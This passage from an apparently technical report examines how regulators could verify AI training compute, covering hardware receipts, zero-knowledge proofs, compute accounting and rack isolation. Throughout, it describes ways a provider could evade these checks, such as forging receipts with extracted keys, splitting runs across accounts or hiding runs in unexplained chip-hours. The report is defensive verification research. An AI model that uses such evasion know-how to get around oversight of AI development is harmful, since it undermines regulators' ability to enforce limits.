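| Job | Starts from | New computation | Count on the receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1, at provider A | Random weights | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Job 2, at provider B | Result of job 1 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Job 3, at provider A under another account | Result of job 2 | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |

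The third receipt shows that the model has passed 10^26 FLOP, even though no single job came close to that total and nobody compared the two providers' billing records. The count stays attached to the weights, so the verifier doesn't have to work out which accounts belong to the same customer. The second provider would also learn how much training the model had already received.

Parallel work makes the counting harder. Suppose two chips each perform one unit of work and then combine their results, which gives a correct count of 2. If each chip then performs another unit starting from the combined result, both receipts show 3. Adding these gives 6, but the chips have done only 4 units of work. With thousands of chips combining results at every training step, the error would soon become enormous. The receipts would therefore have to record each chip's contribution separately, so that each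 is counted only once.

Synthetic data raise a similar question. The receipt for a text written by a model could count the computation spent writing it, which the EU includes in the training total. But that count shouldn't include the computation used to train the model that wrote the text. Otherwise, a small model trained on a few texts from a large one would appear to have passed the threshold. A receipt would need separate totals for the two kinds of computation.

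To show that no run passed a threshold, each guarantee processor would store the highest FLOP count attached to any result its chip had produced. At the end of the period, every chip on the register would sign a statement that this count was below, say, 10^26 FLOP, excluding results from the listed runs. The guarantee processors could combine the statements so that the verifier learns only whether every chip passed. Petrie and colleagues expect flexHEGs to support claims such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" without revealing the exact number, and to show that no model above a threshold was ever trained on a particular set of devices.

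This works only if results can't be separated from their receipts. If weights could leave the protected system and return as ordinary data, the count would restart at zero. Petrie and colleagues describe a feature that could help by encrypting weights before they leave a device, so that only approved devices can decrypt them. The system would also need a rule for outside models, such as those that anyone can download.

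A simpler rule might be enough for chips that only do small jobs. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted connections that could limit how many chips work together. A provider could then exempt small groups of chips from detailed receipts, as long as it limited traffic between the groups.

### Development time and tampering

Nobody can buy a flexHEG chip yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security and the complexity of their rules. They expect much of the development funding to come from two existing sources of demand: AI companies that want to protect their models and the enforcement of American export controls.

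Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that custom chips for verification take six to ten years to specify, manufacture, certify and install. They think an open design would take even longer because states would have to agree on it. They propose a competing method, so they have some reason to stress the delays. Scher and colleagues gave a more optimistic estimate of two to five years for security mechanisms in chips, but a verifier who needs evidence for 2027 can't count on either technology.

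The provider could also open the chips, which are in its own buildings. If it extracted a signing key, it could forge any receipt. A single false receipt could lower the count for a whole run, because every later receipt builds on it. Guarantee processors are therefore a greater liability than ordinary sensors if the enclosure fails.

Petrie and colleagues rely mainly on the enclosure to protect against tampering. If someone tries to open it, a separate tamper-detection system wipes the secret keys, and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses in it. To ensure that weaknesses found later are fixed, the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it receives regular firmware updates, for example every three months. The states involved would also monitor the supply chain, since someone could alter the chip before the enclosure is sealed.

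Random inspections add some protection. A provider that bypassed the guarantee processors would have to tamper with every chip in the hidden run, so a random sample large enough to expose missing chips would probably include a tampered one. Inspectors would still have to recognise the damage. Inspections help much less if altering one chip is enough to falsify a count. To guard against that, each chip should also report its own total work, so the verifier can compare the receipts with the work of all the chips involved.

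None of this proves that an enclosure can resist a state. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, including states, as an open problem. A regulator dealing with a domestic company doesn't need a perfect enclosure, because a damaged one would be grounds for an investigation and the company would face penalties.

### Commitment, proof and verification

A cryptographic proof doesn't require the verifier to trust the chip that did the work. It has three parts. In the **commitment**, the party giving the proof publishes a short fingerprint of secret data, such as a model's weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) gives a hash as an example. The party can't change the weights later without changing the fingerprint.

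For large files, the fingerprint is often the top hash of a *Merkle tree*. The program divides the file into pieces and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The owner can later show that a piece belongs to the file by revealing that piece and one hash from each level below the root. For a billion pieces, that takes about 30 hashes.

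In the **proof**, the party shows that a calculation with the committed data gave the stated result. In the **verification**, the other side checks this with much less work than the calculation itself took. A check for multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers that make up most of an AI model's work, shows how that is possible. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

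**A × (B × r) = C × r**

If each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns, multiplying A by B takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, but the test takes about 6 × 10^8, about 3,300 times fewer. If C is wrong and *r* comes from a large enough range of numbers, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

The test relies on exact arithmetic. AI chips normally round after each operation, so the two sides would differ slightly even for an honestly computed result. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one AI chips usually perform.

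A *zero-knowledge proof* also hides the secret data. For inference, it can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. For training, it would show that applying the committed procedure to the committed data, starting from the committed weights, produces the final weights. It could also give the number of operations this takes. The verifier would see the fingerprints and the number of operations, but not the model or the data.

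### What proofs cost

Proofs of training are still rare and limited to small or partial jobs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an early system called zkDL handled image models with tens of millions of parameters. VeriLoRA, from 2026, can prove one step of low-rank adaptation on a model with 13 billion parameters, including the corrections and the update to the weights. The proof takes about 250 seconds on an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days on one chip. Low-rank adaptation changes only a small set of added weights, so proving full training would take more computation.

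Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the computation needed for training by about 500,000. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, so proving it would take about 3.5 trillion. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were H100s, they would need almost 20 years to produce the proof. Rothblum, writing on the blog of the proof company Succinct, puts the overhead of general-purpose proof systems at ten thousand to a million times the original computation, though it has fallen steadily.

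Researchers have made much more progress on inference. The table's figures for older systems come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. Those for VerInf and FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, come from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
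| ZKML | Inference | 81 million | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One pass through the model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of low-rank adaptation | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| VerInf | Inference on 1,000 tokens | 400 billion | 14.3 hours |
| FlashProve | Inference on 1,024 tokens | 400 billion | About 9 seconds |

FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf on the same model, though the comparison is rough because the hardware and text lengths differ.

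### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a way for users to check that an answer came from a particular model. Without such a check, a service that passes requests to several models could secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the text. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

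The test model was a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that stores each weight in 4 bits. It has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that the program needs one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and a server with about 290 gigabytes. It loads the weights one part at a time, so the whole model doesn't have to fit on the GPU.

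Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. An H100 then produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes about 17 seconds on a processor with 24 threads, or 21 seconds on a single thread, and needs no GPU.

The proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, needed to process the same text. At that ratio, the provider with 60,000 chips running chatbots would need another 4.2 to 5.7 million chips to prove every answer. The ratio could be lower for a real chatbot, because vLLM was processing the text as a prompt, which takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer.

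A verifier could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of requests. For 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens, the proofs would take about eight hours to generate on one H100 and total 56 gigabytes. A single machine could check them in about 14 hours. This is little computation, though repeating the requests on a trusted cluster would take even less. As with re-execution, the provider would have to commit to its record of all requests and answers before it knew which ones were in the sample.

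#### Limits of the prototype

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only for models that consist of many "experts", and it hides the model's weights but not its design. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

The integer arithmetic may be the biggest obstacle for a cloud provider. The proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the most likely next token, whereas commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and often choose among likely tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, none matched at every token. A looser test can accept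 such replies, but it gives weaker evidence about which model produced them.

Anthropic and its partners at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare proved the security of the protocol in Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs by computer. They wrote one verification program in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the guarantees don't extend to the C++ program. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand. Anthropic has published all the code but doesn't maintain it, and Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic's commercial services would use FlashProve.

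In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims to remove the main obstacle with a method that can prove answers from ordinary floating-point services, including random choices and requests processed together. So far, the main demonstration uses a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and takes about 450 seconds of GPU time. The formal argument that this version keeps the weights secret is also incomplete.

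Companies are trying to turn the idea into products. According to Infobae, Attestable claims to prove 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model from FlashProve's, but has not published its code. Gensyn's Verde relies instead on repeating the computation. Such products let a customer check which model produced an answer, so a cloud provider might adopt them for commercial reasons even if no law required it.

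### A proposal for proving frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue in their June 2026 proposal that proofs of full training runs could become practical if the proof system only checked samples of the work. Their method has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. At every training step, the GPUs also hash selected intermediate results in each layer of the model. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
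3. After the developer can no longer change this record, the verifier picks a training step and some random numbers within its results.
4. The developer repeats the chosen work on its own GPUs, then proves in zero knowledge that the numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed, including the rounding. It breaks each number into its sign, exponent and digits, which are whole numbers, and checks them with small equations. A multiplication and an addition together take about 90 equations. Checking a single number in the product of two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices takes about 1.5 million, so the verifier can practically check only a sample.

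If a verifier checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from a result, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of the result's numbers is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the chance rises to about 1 per cent. In any step it checked, the verifier would easily find undeclared training that had replaced a large part of the declared work.

Each proof would also update a total:

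**operations after step t = operations after step t − 1 + operations in step t**

The developer sets a maximum before training, and each proof must show that the total is still below it. The verifier could then check a number for the size of a run instead of relying on the developer's own statement. As with flexHEG receipts, the count continues from one step to the next, but here it covers only the run that the developer committed to.

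The network taps are essential because the proof establishes only that the numbers are consistent with each other. Without an independent record of what the machines actually exchanged, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place.

#### The estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They put the extra cost for the developer at roughly 2 to 10 per cent, or $2 to $10 million for a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the extra cost comes from software that produces exactly the same result every time. Nobody has yet measured the cost of the complete system.

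The figure for repeatable software comes from a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, where the slowdown was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The slowdown is much larger in some common arrangements. One part of the backward pass slows down by 23 to 82 per cent, depending on the length of the text. When several chips share the work of a single layer, making their communication repeatable can reduce its speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The low estimate therefore depends partly on software that still has to be written.

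The proposal lists 13 open problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has demonstrated one for a model with a million or more parameters. This claim is hard to reconcile with the results they cite for zkDL and VeriLoRA. They may mean a proof of the floating-point arithmetic itself, since both systems convert it to whole numbers. If proving the backward pass turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the method.

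The design also covers only *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, and only their initial training in a single data centre. It leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models, so the two methods don't yet cover both training and inference for the same model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the missing cases as extensions of their design, but many large models now involve at least one of them.

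### From individual jobs to the whole fleet

A developer could prove that one training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP, then start another the next day without making a cryptographic commitment to it, and the proof would not reveal the second run. A proof of inference, like repeating the inference and getting the same output, doesn't show what the chips did the rest of the time. It also doesn't show which chips produced the answer, since the company could have generated the proof later on another machine.

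To close this gap, the verifier needs a way to notice when a large job has no proof. Network taps could provide this if they covered all connections between the provider's servers. Traffic with no matching commitment would then point to an undeclared job. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' taps can't record traffic inside a server, but this matters little for eight-chip servers, because eight H100s perform only about 10^23 FLOP a year.

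Guarantee processors have an advantage here because they could count all the work on their chips, including undeclared work. But they could not count work on chips that lack one. If a provider replaced 80,000 of its 100,000 H100s with flexHEG versions, the other 20,000 could still perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for two runs of 10^26 FLOP, even if every receipt from the new chips were correct. The provider would have to account for the old chips by other means, such as re-execution, or show that they were off.

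A proof that a job took 10^25 FLOP doesn't show how long the job occupied covered chips. On H100s, it could have taken 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation or twice as many at 20 per cent. Running it at 40 per cent instead of 20 would free 6.9 million chip-hours, enough for another run of the same size. The verifier therefore also has to match each proven job to particular chips and times before subtracting it from the provider's capacity.

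## Comparing the computation available with the computation explained

Once the verifier has matched every verified job to particular chips and times, it can subtract the computation those jobs used from the total the fleet could have performed. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, a term earlier work used for estimating how much computation one customer had consumed. If the verified jobs account for nearly all of the total, no large undeclared job can have run on the chips included in the accounting.

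In chip-hours, the balance is:

**unexplained remainder = available chip-hours − verified training − verified inference − verified other work − verified idle time + measurement error**

The verifier adds the error to find the largest amount of chip time that could have gone to something else. If the meters could have missed 1 per cent of the chip-hours, it has to assume that they did. When several entries contain errors, it should add the errors up in full. Accidental errors often cancel out, but a provider that is hiding something could skew every entry in the same direction.

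The table shows a hypothetical quarter for the provider with 100,000 H100s. The provider declares the same mix of work as before, and the verifier has confirmed most of it.

| | Declared, million chip-hours | Verified, million chip-hours | Verified share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 32.4 | 31.3 | 14.5% |
| Chatbots | 129.6 | 121.0 | 56% |
| Simulations | 10.8 | 9.7 | 4.5% |
| Chips switched off | 43.2 | 43.2 | 20% |
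| **Total** | **216.0** | **205.2** | **95%** |
| Available but not verified | | 10.8 | 5% |
| Measurement error | | 2.2 | 1% |
| **Unexplained remainder** | | **13.0** | **6%** |

The provider's own figures add up perfectly, so the whole remainder comes from what the verifier couldn't confirm or measure. To find out whether a reportable run would fit into it, the verifier converts the chip-hours into operations:

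**largest hidden run in FLOP = unexplained remainder × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s per chip × best plausible utilisation**

At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation, 13 million chip-hours would be enough for a training run of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider can rule out unreported runs at or above a given threshold only if this figure is below that threshold. For this one quarter, it could therefore rule out an unreported run of 10^26 FLOP, but not one of 10^25.

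Developers already use the first part of this formula. *Piccolo* (2026) reports about 6,300 chip-hours for training models with 27 billion parameters on Alibaba's chips, and multiplies them by 3,600 seconds per hour and a reference peak rate to get 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP. It adds that the number of operations the chips performed depends on the speed they achieved. This small total covers 647 separate training attempts, which gives an idea of how many entries a large provider's accounts would contain.

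Utilisation of 40 per cent is realistic for a large run. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, also assumes 40 per cent and cites 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 405B. But a hidden run that used 8-bit numbers and reached 50 per cent utilisation could perform 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 13 million chip-hours. The calculations below assume 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit numbers, so a cautious verifier should multiply the results by 2.5.

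### Three ways to fill in the accounts

Even good sensors cannot directly measure how fast a chip is computing. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to compare the computation available with the computation explained, using sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. All three rely on other methods, such as re-execution, to check that the declared jobs are genuine.

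| Option | How the verifier estimates the total | How much of it a declared job explains |
|---|---|---|
| A: Assume efficient work | Counts the hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × a high estimate of utilisation) |
| B: Estimate operations | Calculates a high estimate of operations from power and other measurements | Declared operations × a low estimate of how many operations the chips performed for each necessary one |
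| C: Match patterns | Counts the hours in which chips were active | The chip-hours whose measurements look as they should for that job |

#### Option A

Suppose a customer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s, and the verifier assumes that a well-written program reaches 50 per cent utilisation. The verifier would then count 5.6 million chip-hours as explained. If the customer's program reached only 40 per cent, the run took 7.0 million chip-hours, and a fifth of that time goes into the remainder even though nobody did anything wrong. Training takes up 15 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours in the example, so this error would add 3 percentage points to the remainder. Overestimating the chatbots' best speed by a tenth would add more than 5 percentage points.

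The verifier can't simply accept the utilisation the customer reports, since an understated figure would leave time for a hidden run. It needs the best achievable figure for each kind of job. Baker and colleagues suggest taking this from similar jobs on similar clusters, or calculating it from a theoretical model of the hardware. They also suggest that the verifier help honest operators reach that speed, with compensation if necessary. Between rival states, the verifier may also have to check the chip's peak rate, since the manufacturer could be helping the provider. It could compare the chip with a known one, or have a laboratory take a sample apart layer by layer and scan it.

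#### Option B

The second option counts operations instead of hours. The verifier measures the chips' energy use over the whole period and multiplies it by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. If 80,000 busy H100s each draw 700 watts and perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days, the total is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 5 per cent error in the estimate of operations per unit of energy would make that total wrong by 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the EU's threshold.

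An error of that size would be easy to make. The energy each operation takes depends on the number format and the cooling, as well as on memory access and clock speed. The time of day also has an effect, and Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. The same power reading can also fit several kinds of work that involve different numbers of operations, so the verifier would have to reject declarations that consistently give the lowest number.

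More detailed metering reduces the error but costs more. A few ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to estimate and subtract the power that cooling, network equipment and other processors use. To measure each chip precisely, the provider may have to install thousands of devices, one between each chip and its power supply.

#### Option C

The third option does not rely on utilisation or energy efficiency. The verifier learns what a verified job should look like from outside, such as how its power draw and network traffic change over time, and counts the chip-hours that match this pattern. Kimpson's current measurements, described in the section on classification, are an early attempt at this. The verifier can get the expected pattern by running the job on similar hardware that it trusts, or the provider can calculate the pattern from a model.

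Researchers do not yet know whether a provider could finish the declared work in fewer chip-hours while the measurements still showed the expected pattern for the full time. Baker and colleagues want this tested before anyone relies on the method. They consider the method a useful addition to Option A because a new technique that made training faster than the verifier assumed would probably also change the pattern.

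None of the three is ready for use. Baker and colleagues' list of open research problems includes how to estimate a job's best utilisation and its physical pattern. Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more optimistic in 2024, rating compute accounting as moderately feasible and estimating that it would take less than a year to develop.

### Work that the chips do twice

During training, a model produces many intermediate results as it processes a batch, and it needs them again when it works backwards to calculate the corrections. For a large model, these results can fill much of the chips' memory. *NSP* (2026), a paper on training with long texts, describes the usual solution, which is to discard some of them and compute them again when they are needed. This saves memory, but the chips do part of the work twice.

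By the usual rule of thumb, a program that repeats the whole prediction step performs 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, a third more. Scher and Thiergart give an example with more repetition, in which a provider declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

Engineers therefore distinguish two kinds of utilisation. *Model FLOP utilisation* counts only the operations that training requires, while *hardware FLOP utilisation* also counts repeated operations. A chip that reaches 40 per cent on the first measure reaches 53 per cent on the second if it repeats the whole prediction step.

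Re-execution doesn't settle which figure to use in the accounts. If the verifier repeats a segment and gets the declared weights, it knows how many operations the segment needed, but not how many the original chips performed, because repeating operations doesn't change the weights. If the verifier accepts 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Scher and Thiergart's run, a provider that repeated nothing could have used 5 × 10^24 FLOP for another purpose. If the verifier accepts only 10^25 FLOP, an honest provider that repeated operations can't account for a third of its chips' computation.

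Over a whole fleet, the uncertainty soon exceeds the EU's threshold. The example provider declared 32.4 million chip-hours of training. If it says that a quarter of that time went into repeated operations and the verifier can't check this, the 8.1 million chip-hours in doubt are enough for a hidden run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A fixed allowance for all jobs wouldn't work well either, because two runs of the same size can include very different amounts of repeated work. According to *NSP*, developers can choose to recompute entire layers of a model or only individual parts. One of those parts, called attention, takes much more computation to repeat when the texts in the data are long.

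Baker and colleagues mention banning repeated operations, but expect this to make training substantially less efficient. They also suggest that developers may have to submit two versions of their code, one in a standard layout that is easy to check and one that runs at the original speed. The verifier would confirm that both give similar results, and could then time the second version on the same type of chip. If it counts only that time as explained by the job, it doesn't need to know how many operations the chips repeated. The verifier has to time the code with the fastest settings that fit into the original cluster's memory, since the provider could otherwise submit slower code than it ran.

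Crashes are another source of repeated work, because everything since the last checkpoint is lost. *Checkmate* (2025) reports that Meta had 419 failures while training Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 GPUs. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure would erase 4,096 chip-hours of work on average. The total would be 1.7 million chip-hours, enough for 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than twice the floor in the strong claim. The lost steps leave no checkpoint, so the provider would have to document them another way, such as with hashes of each step or power readings that show the chips working and then stopping.

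Inference causes much less trouble here because it normally performs each operation only once. The problem therefore arises mainly in the training clusters, where the verifier also has its best evidence about the jobs.

### Public accounts of how AI companies use their chips

In November 2026, researchers proposed that AI companies regularly publish accounts of this kind for a different purpose, which is to slow down, or "pace", the development of more capable AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had suggested in August that the US government could require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 per cent of their computation on serving customers and 25 per cent on published safety research. Auditors with as much access as a trusted employee would check that the computation declared as serving customers was actually used for that.

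In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on AI development, including a rule that authorities must approve large training runs in advance, needs such accounts. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody was watching. Auditors would have to check that the company uses the computation they can see as it claims, and that it has no other computation they can't see. A provider's claim that its chips weren't used for unreported runs needs the same two checks.

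Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job with its chip-hours, type of chip, time and user. For research jobs, it adds the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs they started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later goes into training. It also keeps the text, unless it has promised the customer not to.
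2. **Classification.** The company converts all chip types into one unit. AI systems and staff then separate the jobs that make its models more capable from those that don't. The company also estimates idle time, which includes spare machines, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use.
3. **Publication.** Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the share of each kind of work, its method, the conversion rates between chips, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 of the projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the computation they used.
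4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64 per cent of the computation goes to research that improves capabilities and 19 per cent to serving customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers and also feeds back into training. Filters against misuse and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle.

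Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them somewhere false statements have serious consequences, such as a company's financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves.

The researchers say their basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent despite those incentives. This figure is for a proposed system and doesn't come from an actual audit. Two of their biggest concerns are computation obtained from outside the company and misclassified research, since both can distort the figures without anyone openly lying.

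Dean and Larsen also intend it to measure what share of a company's computation goes to research that improves capabilities, not to find hidden training runs. If a company labels an experiment as safety research when it improves the company's models, the accounting will be wrong, but a reporting rule is unaffected as long as the experiment is small. An accurate disclosure can also fail to reveal a reportable run. If the company in the example had 100,000 H100s, its 64 per cent would come to 2 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter. The published share would be the same whether the company used that computation for thousands of small experiments or for two runs of 10^26 FLOP.

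The logs behind the disclosure would be far more useful to a verifier than the published shares. They link jobs to each other and to their code and data, so an auditor could use them to add up the parts of a split run. They also group generated training data and the trial answers from reinforcement learning with training, much as the strong claim does. A cloud provider could compare the chip-hours in a customer's log with its own invoices to find any rented chips the customer had left out.

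### How accurate the accounts have to be

Suppose a provider's accounts were similarly accurate and left 6 per cent of all chip-hours unexplained every quarter, as in the first table. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained chip-hours in one quarter would be enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. But a hidden run could last longer than a quarter. Over the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a frontier run, six quarters of unexplained chip-hours would be enough for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The provider could therefore pass each quarterly check for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and still have had enough unexplained time for a run above it.

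With a million chips, the remainder is large enough for 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP in a single quarter, so the same percentage that is almost enough for the smaller provider at the American threshold is useless for the larger one.

The next table shows the largest remainder that would still let the provider rule out a hidden run. "Any" means the chips couldn't reach the threshold in that time, even if the verifier knew nothing about their work.

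| Chips that could work together | 10^25 FLOP, one quarter | 10^25 FLOP, six quarters | 10^26 FLOP, one quarter | 10^26 FLOP, six quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.05% | 3.2% | 0.54% |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 0.54% | 32% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 5.4% | Any | 54% |
| 1,000 | Any | 54% | Any | Any |

For a threshold of 10^26, a provider with 100,000 chips has to explain about 95 per cent of its chip-hours over 18 months. That is demanding but seems achievable if the provider turns off spare chatbot chips at night. For a threshold of 10^25, it has to explain about 99.5 per cent, so a 1 per cent error in a power meter would exceed the 0.5 per cent that may go unexplained. A provider with a million chips has to explain 99.5 per cent for the higher threshold and 99.95 per cent for the lower one, and none of Baker and colleagues' three options looks capable of either for a whole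 fleet.

If a hidden run could use 8-bit numbers and reach 50 per cent utilisation, every limit in the table would be 2.5 times stricter. The provider with 100,000 chips would then have to explain about 98 per cent of its available computation at the higher threshold.

Newer chips tighten the limits further because they do more computation per hour. Lucid Computing calculates that 10^27 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 system with 8-bit numbers. The same number of chip-hours on H100s with 16-bit numbers yields only 10^26 FLOP. Lucid Computing seems to have used the doubled peak rate that manufacturers quote for calculations with many zeros, so the real difference may be closer to fivefold than tenfold. A provider that replaced all its H100s with these chips would need accounts at least five times as accurate to make the same claim.

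The percentages count every unexplained chip-hour as equally useful for training, which is too pessimistic. A remainder of 6 per cent could mean that each of the 100,000 chips has almost an hour and a half of unexplained time a day, at different times. It could also mean that 6,000 connected chips have unexplained time for the entire quarter. A large run would be much easier to fit into the second pattern, so the accounts should show where the unexplained hours are as well as how many.

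Accidental mistakes in the logs partly cancel out over several quarters, but a meter that reads 1 per cent too low will do so every quarter. A provider that hides a run also has no reason to let its errors average out.

### Smaller units and slower links

The lower rows of the table suggest that dividing the chips into separate units would help. If a provider divides 100,000 chips into 100 units of 1,000 and can show that no two units could have worked on the same training run, the unexplained computation in each unit no longer adds up to one large run. Over six quarters, the provider would have to explain only about half of each unit's time to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, the verifier wouldn't need to know anything about what the chips did. The provider has to limit the links between units as well as account for them separately, because otherwise a run could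 still use a few per cent of every unit.

Scher and Thiergart suggest closed groups of about 128 chips, smaller than the pods in Cankaya's design, with outside links that can carry text but not the updates of an ordinary training run. The inspector checks the network equipment and the cameras that watch it, and needs no access to code. Scher and Thiergart judged this highly feasible within a year. They also point out that if a group is too poorly connected to take part in a large run, it no longer matters for the accounts whether its declared jobs were inefficient or its chips repeated some of their work. One drawback is that services handling images or video need more traffic.

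Lucid Computing's more detailed design treats each rack of 72 GPUs as a unit, with a device at its boundary that limits traffic to one gigabit a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. The company estimates that this is at least twice what the busiest legitimate service would need. A router assigns users' requests to racks at random, which makes it hard for one rack to send data to another specific rack. The racks only run inference, so if a model calls a web search tool, a program outside the rack runs the search and returns the result as a new request.

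Lucid Computing estimates that training a model with 60 trillion parameters, which it considers about ten times the size of today's largest, would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours under these limits as usual. The company used an AI system to generate the analysis behind this estimate, and nobody had yet built or attacked the design when the analysis was published.

These results provide little evidence about models near the reporting thresholds. Much of the estimated slowdown occurs because a 60-trillion-parameter model is far too big for one rack, and Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for smaller models. Under its lowest assumption, 8 bytes per parameter, training a 500-billion-parameter model takes 4 terabytes of memory, which fits within a rack's 13.5 terabytes. The traffic limit is also well above what training over the internet now needs. At one gigabit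 a second, a site in the Covenant-72B run could have sent all its updates in less than 16 hours. For a reporting rule, the limit would have to be much lower, perhaps close to the 100 kilobytes a second per rack suggested for text services.

Even perfect isolation between racks would not always be enough. By Lucid Computing's figures, a single rack could perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, on its own in about 13 months, or in a little over two years if the peak rate is half as high. The provider would therefore still need to account for each rack's use to rule out a run of that size, though at the faster rate it would have to explain only about a quarter of the rack's time over 18 months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take one rack 11 years or more, so isolation alone would rule it out.

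The provider can't divide up its training clusters in this way, because its customers' declared runs need the fast connections. If the example provider's training runs on one cluster of 15,000 H100s, the verifier has to explain about 96 per cent of that cluster's time over six quarters for a threshold of 10^25, and 64 per cent for 10^26. That is still much easier than explaining 99.5 per cent of the whole fleet's time. It would also make sense to install the first chips with guarantee processors in the training cluster. The running counts that Petrie and colleagues propose would record how many operations those chips performed, including repeated ones, so the verifier would no longer have to estimate them from power or time.

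## Protecting customers' secrets and limiting surveillance

Complete records of how a cloud provider's chips were used would show who rented them, when, and for what. Customers expect the provider to keep much of this private, and some would leave if it gave the details to a regulator or a foreign state. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) warns that checking an AI system's work can expose sensitive data even if the system itself leaks nothing.

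### Who could lose what

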